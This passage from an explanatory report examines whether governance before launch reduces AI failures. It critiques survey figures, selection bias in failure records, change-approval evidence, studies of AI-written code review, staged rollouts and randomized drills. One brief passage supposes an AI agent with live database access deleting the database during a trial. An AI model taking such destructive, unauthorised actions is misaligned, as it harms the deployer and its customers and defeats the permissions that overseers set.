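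ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the European answers than they support. It suggests that in most organisations a faulty AI system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, because only 21% of respondents said they could halt one within that time. But 59% said they didn't know how quickly they could halt one, and some of their employers may be able to do it within half an hour.

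When asked about responsibility, 28% of respondents worldwide named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of information security. They work for different organisations, which can reasonably make different choices, so the variety of answers doesn't show confusion. The 20% who didn't know are better evidence of a problem. Even respondents who named the board may not have identified someone who can order a shutdown at night.

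The 36% who said people approve most AI actions beforehand may include both careful reviewers and people who click "accept" every minute. Another 11% said people intervene only when something alerts them, and 20% didn't know how people oversee AI decisions. The poll didn't measure how long each approval takes or how many errors reviewers catch. Intervening only after an alert may be adequate for a system that suggests meeting times but far too little for one that can delete customer records.

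ISACA's press releases give the respondents' professions but not the recruitment method or the response rate. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, and several respondents may work for the same large employer. ISACA also sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, and advertises them in the same releases as the results.

The poll is nevertheless unusual in asking separately about written policies and tests. It found that 38% had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, while 12% reported a regularly tested way to shut AI down. Many organisations therefore probably have rules for using AI but have not practised stopping it. A follow-up could ask each organisation to name one AI system, the person authorised to stop it, the date of the last shutdown test and how long that test took. Asking three people at the same company would also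 show whether they agree.

### Projects that never went live

Two widely quoted figures do not measure how often AI systems fail in operation, although they seem to show that AI fails most of the time. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, about 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. The claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots produce no measurable return comes from an MIT report.

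SAN, an American news site, cites S&P's 42% figure as evidence that companies increasingly "walk back" AI projects, in an article about Starbucks' stock counter and Air Canada's chatbot. Those two systems were already serving stores and customers, whereas S&P, which the article also quotes, was writing about projects that failed to get from "proof-of-concept to production". An abandoned project could be a model that a company tested on last year's sales, found useless and dropped before any customer depended on it.

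The 42% is also a share of companies, not projects, so a company that drops two of its three experiments counts the same as one that drops 200 of 300. The increase from 17% may partly reflect a rush to start projects that had little chance of working. The survey links the rising failure rate to pressure to deliver generative AI projects quickly.

The 95% comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by researchers in MIT's NANDA project. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put such a tool into production with a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about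 one in four succeeded.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better in the same report, with 50% of organisations piloting them and 40% putting them into use. The researchers judged success largely from what people told them, not from company accounts. A tool can also work as intended without a visible effect on profit. In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax, the same share as a year earlier, although more large companies were scaling agents. But a system can also be in business use for years before it fails, as Knight Capital's router was.

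Abandoning many projects before launch can be a sign of good governance. Suppose one company tests 100 AI systems and launches 20, of which one fails in operation. Another also tests 100 but launches 80, of which 16 fail. Only the first company would be among S&P's 42%, because it abandoned most of its projects, but 5% of its live systems failed, compared with 20% of the second company's.

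## Comparisons: does governance before launch change the outcome?

A company that tests 100 AI systems and launches only 20 may have few failures because its tests caught the bad systems, or because it kept only easy projects that would have run smoothly without tests. Governance before launch makes a difference only if the same systems would have failed more often, or done more harm, without it. Researchers can't launch the same system with and without governance at once, so they have to compare groups of launches that are as similar as possible.

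### What 100 failures leave out

Failed AI systems have to be compared with successful ones to tell whether governance before launch is associated with fewer failures. Suppose 80 of 100 systems that failed in operation had no pre-deployment governance, and neither did 720 of 900 systems that ran without trouble. The share without governance is 80% in both groups, so these figures show no association between governance and failure.

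| | Failed | Ran without trouble | Total | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No governance | 80 | 720 | 800 | 10% |
| Governance | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| All deployments | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The share without governance is 80% among the failures and 80% among the successes, so governance made no difference to the failure rate.

If instead only 360 of the 900 successful systems lacked governance, then 80 of 440 systems without governance failed (18%), compared with 20 of 560 systems with it (less than 4%). The 100 failures are the same in both examples, so someone who has only the failures can't tell whether governance is useless or is associated with a failure rate four-fifths lower. Inquiries, post-mortems and incident registers provide data only for the "Failed" column.

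A complete table can still mislead, because companies choose which systems to govern. Suppose governance halves the chance of failure, from 20% to 10% for risky systems and from 2% to 1% for simple ones. Companies govern 90 of their 100 risky systems but only 100 of their 1,000 simple ones. Of the 190 governed systems, 10 fail (5%). Of the 910 ungoverned systems, 20 fail (2%). Governed systems fail more than twice as often, even though governance halved the risk of each one. Governance can also look more effective than it is, if companies with skilled staff govern more of their systems and would have had fewer failures anyway.

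AWS and Replit both added safeguards after their incidents, but comparing a company before and after adding them doesn't show whether they worked. If a company has a 10% chance of such an incident each year, it has a 90% chance of a year without one even if the new safeguards do nothing.

### Approval boards and failed changes

Software teams can offer better data because they change live systems often and record many of the results. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google, has surveyed such teams for over a decade. One of its measures is the change fail rate, the share of changes to live software that cause a failure.

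At many companies, a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee of people outside the team that wrote the change) must approve each change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that this slows delivery, and that DORA found no evidence linking more formal outside review to lower change fail rates. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted by Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports separate research in which companies that sent every change to a board had no better availability or change failure rates.

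These findings are correlations, so boards may still prevent some failures. A bank with fragile old software may be more likely to require a board, which could hide the board's benefit. The findings also concern people who approve a change based on a description of it. They are evidence against substituting approval for testing, but they don't show that acceptance tests or rehearsing how to stop the system are useless.

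Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes to live systems at financial firms. According to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), the firms' change-approval boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms rejected none during 2019. A board that rejects nothing may be a formality, or it may help by prompting teams to fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. To find out, the regulator would have to compare the failure rate of approved changes with that of similar changes made without a board's approval.

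Rules on model risk in banking are closer to AI governance. In guidance issued in 2011, US bank regulators asked banks to have each model checked by people who did not build it, and to keep monitoring it in use. A researcher could compare losses from model errors at banks that followed this guidance thoroughly and at banks that did the minimum, but supervisors keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential. The banking example shows that a large industry can organise this kind of checking, but not how many losses it prevents.

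### AI use and unstable releases

Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, DORA's annual survey, compares people who work in similar conditions but use AI to different degrees. Those who used and trusted AI more reported faster software delivery and better products, but also more instability, meaning less reliable releases. In the previous year's survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% rise in instability.

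In the survey, instability was linked to worse products and more burnout, and Google found no sign that greater use of AI weakened those links. This gives little support to the argument, made by some people, that more faults are acceptable if AI also helps teams fix them quickly.

Google also tested 15 practices that might help teams get more from AI, and found good evidence for seven. Three of them are close to pre-deployment governance:

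- **A clear position on AI.** Where staff knew which tools they could use and whether the rules applied to them, AI went with larger gains in individual effectiveness and organisational performance. The survey measured whether the position was clear, not what it permitted, and staff also scored higher if they felt that their employer expected them to use AI.
- **Small batches.** Where teams made changes in small pieces, AI went with better products and less friction at work, but with slightly smaller gains in individual effectiveness.
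- **Frequent rollback.** Where teams often returned software to an earlier version, AI went with better team performance. Google adds that relying on rollback "does not directly reduce instability".

Google reports benefits from the seven practices, but reduced instability isn't one of them. This result doesn't support the idea that a clear policy prevents failures, though the survey didn't measure the most relevant precautions, such as restricted permissions or a tested way to stop the system. The question about rollback is also ambiguous, since a team may use rollback often because it has practised or because its changes often fail.

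The survey relies on what people reported at one moment, and Google describes its results as comparisons, not proven effects.

### Twice the output with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company instead of a survey. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it makes the change part of the program. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

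| | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer roughly doubled, though AI may not have caused all of the increase. After adjusting for company-wide changes in the same month, He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 46%, and some of their other methods give lower estimates.

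The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. The company had the same problem as a warehouse whose two reviewers face 600 changes a day, and it responded mainly by having AI tools do more of the reviewing.

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. Both results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

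They are much weaker evidence about operational harm. He and colleagues warn that their measures "miss defects, incidents, and maintainability". Staff revert a change only after they notice a problem, and the fault in Knight Capital's router went unnoticed for seven years. The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays steady. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that increases its changes from 2,000 to 6,200 a month will go from two outages a month to about six.

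The study also doesn't test whether human review prevents failures, because the company reduced human review while expanding AI review. Reverts could have stayed low because the AI tools caught the faults that human reviewers used to catch, because human reviewers had never caught many, or because serious faults had not yet appeared. The company could learn more by having a person also review a random tenth of the AI-reviewed changes and counting the serious faults that only the person finds.

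Other organisations also review AI-written code somewhat less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. These review rates, like those at He and colleagues' company, don't show how many unreviewed changes later caused trouble.

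### Lessons from older disasters

Histories of failure in other industries describe individual cases in more detail, but they lack a comparison group. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) examined 11 cases for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They deliberately looked for some of the most consequential failures, including the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the blood-testing company Theranos.

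They distinguish three kinds of failure. In an institutional failure, leaders never set up the necessary policies or expect anyone to follow them. In a procedural failure, a policy exists, but the organisation's procedures and training don't match it. In a performance failure, an employee doesn't follow the procedure or an automated system doesn't work as intended. Writing a policy isn't enough to prevent all three, since an organisation with a procedural failure already has one. Some of the cases also involve deception, such as Theranos's false claims about its technology. An acceptance test is little help if leaders are willing to misrepresent the results.

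*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) expresses more confidence about prevention. It sorts six incidents that did not involve generative AI into four recurring patterns, and claims that each pattern "names a control that would have interrupted the incident".

Governance before launch could plausibly have changed the outcome for the fast-food chain KFC. In February 2018, it moved its British deliveries from a company with six depots to a single new depot with a new computer system. Within days, most of its roughly 900 restaurants in Britain and Ireland had closed because they had no chicken. If KFC had moved 50 restaurants first, the other 850 would probably have stayed open while it found the problem. The British bank TSB took a similar risk in April 2018, when it moved its customer records to a new system in one weekend. Its two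 data centres had different settings, and for weeks some customers could not log in or saw other people's accounts.

The claim is less convincing for Knight Capital. Darapaneni and colleagues list automated rollback among their controls, but when Knight's staff manually restored the earlier software, they spread the fault to seven more servers. An automatic rollback to the same version could have spread it sooner.

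### Rules that failed and stops that worked

In 2017, attackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit agency. An auditor with a checklist could have marked both scanning and monitoring as in place, but both failed. A patch for the flaw the attackers used came out on 7 March. Equifax scanned its systems for the flaw on 15 March, but the scan missed the vulnerable system. Equifax also had a monitoring tool that could have revealed the stolen data leaving its network, but a digital certificate the tool needed had expired about 19 months earlier. The attackers had access for about 76 days.

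Swedbank, a Swedish bank, had documented controls on software changes. High Scalability argues that such controls don't work, citing a finding by the bank's regulator that "none of the bank's control mechanisms were able to capture the deviation". One example isn't enough to show that, because it leaves out the faulty changes that similar controls caught at other banks.

Successful decisions to pause or stop an AI system get less attention because there is often no harm to report. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and later resumed it with more safeguards. Collections of failures include precautions that didn't work but mostly omit those that did, so they understate how effective governance is. They also overstate the need for governance by omitting careless launches that went well, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

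### What waiting costs

Preparing before launch delays the benefits of a useful system. Suppose an AI scheduler would save a delivery company €20,000 a week, and thorough preparation delays it by 12 weeks, at a cost of €240,000. If the preparation lowers the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 4%, it is worthwhile only if such a failure would cost more than €4 million. A company that schedules parcel vans might reasonably launch sooner than one that schedules ambulances, which should wait. Delaying a security patch also gives attackers more time.

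Some faults may appear only in use, such as Waymo's queue of waiting cars or delivery drivers learning to exploit a new system. Another three months of small-scale testing might not reveal either.

Preparation can also produce paperwork without catching risks. DZone's *Change Control Doesn't Work* points out that the risks in a fully documented change "can sail through the approval process unnoticed". A slow process may also make failures harder to repair. If a board meets once a month, a team may release 40 changes together. When something breaks, the engineers have 40 possible causes to investigate, whereas a team that released them one at a time would usually suspect the latest. Google suspects that AI contributes to instability partly because it produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review.

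A company doesn't always have to give up speed to get stable software, though. In Google's survey, nearly 40% of respondents belonged to two groups of teams that combined above-average speed with low instability. This doesn't show that their speed made them stable.

### Launching small enough to undo

A deployer can answer many of these objections by launching early on a small scale. Suppose a company with 200 depots gives its AI scheduler to five of them. Before the trial starts, the company names someone who can switch the scheduler off, decides which results would end the trial, and keeps the old schedule ready. These steps count as pre-deployment governance even if the paperwork fits on one page.

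If a fault costs each depot €10,000 a day and takes ten days to notice, it would cost €20 million after a launch at all 200 depots, but €500,000 after a launch at five. The fault is just as likely in both cases, so a study that only counted failures would find no benefit from the smaller launch. It would also have to measure how much harm each failure did.

A small launch protects a deployer only if the deployer can notice the harm quickly and reverse it. Uber's car killed someone during testing. An AI agent with access to the live database can delete it as easily during a trial as after a full launch, so the deployer still has to restrict the agent's permissions and set up independent backups first. A company that overpays for houses may not learn of its mistake for four months, well after a two-month trial has appeared to succeed. Problems that depend on scale may not show up in the trial.

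### A fairer test

A staged rollout can also provide the comparison that case reports lack. If the delivery company chooses by lottery which depots get the scheduler first, the first group and the rest should be similar on average. The company can then compare late deliveries in the two groups during the same weeks, so bad weather affects both. If managers choose the depots, they may start with the best-run ones, and the scheduler will look better than it is.

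To test governance itself, the company would have to give every depot the scheduler and randomly choose which ones rehearse switching it off. The study would need to be large because serious failures are rare. If rehearsal cut the share of deployments with a serious failure from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 435 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

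Few companies have 870 comparable deployments, but a company could run a smaller study by holding a surprise drill at every depot and timing how long staff take to stop the scheduler and send out the first van by hand. If the depots that had rehearsed took 20 minutes and the others took three hours, a few dozen depots would probably be enough to show the difference. The company would still have to estimate how much money the faster response would save, or how much harm it would prevent, in a real failure.

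Regulators could compare far more deployments than any one company could. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure take effect in December 2027, but most systems already in use by then will be exempt, so there will be similar systems with and without those duties. Providers of the exempt systems also won't have to report serious incidents under the Act, so regulators will have to collect those reports another way to make the comparison.
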